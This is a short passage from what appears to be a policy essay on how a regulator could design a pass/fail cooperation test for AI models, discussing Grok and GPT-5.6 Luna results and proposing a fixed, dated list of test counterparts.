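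The benefit depends on the rule applying to every relevant model, including those already in use and those whose weights anyone can download. The rule is easy to enforce, but that does not help if it rejects the wrong models. It would pass Grok, which always reached the target but wasted most of its money, and fail GPT-5.6 Luna at 70%, partly because Luna sensibly contributed nothing when there was no risk.

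Even a simple score comes from a test with particular counterparts, whether or not anyone names them. In this example they are copies of the model, which takes only a few words to state. A regulator could keep enforcement simple by setting one pass mark, one dated list of counterparts and one expiry date. Share curves and selection simulations could then inform the next version of the list. Developers would still argue about the list, but they would do so before the test instead of after a model had failed it.
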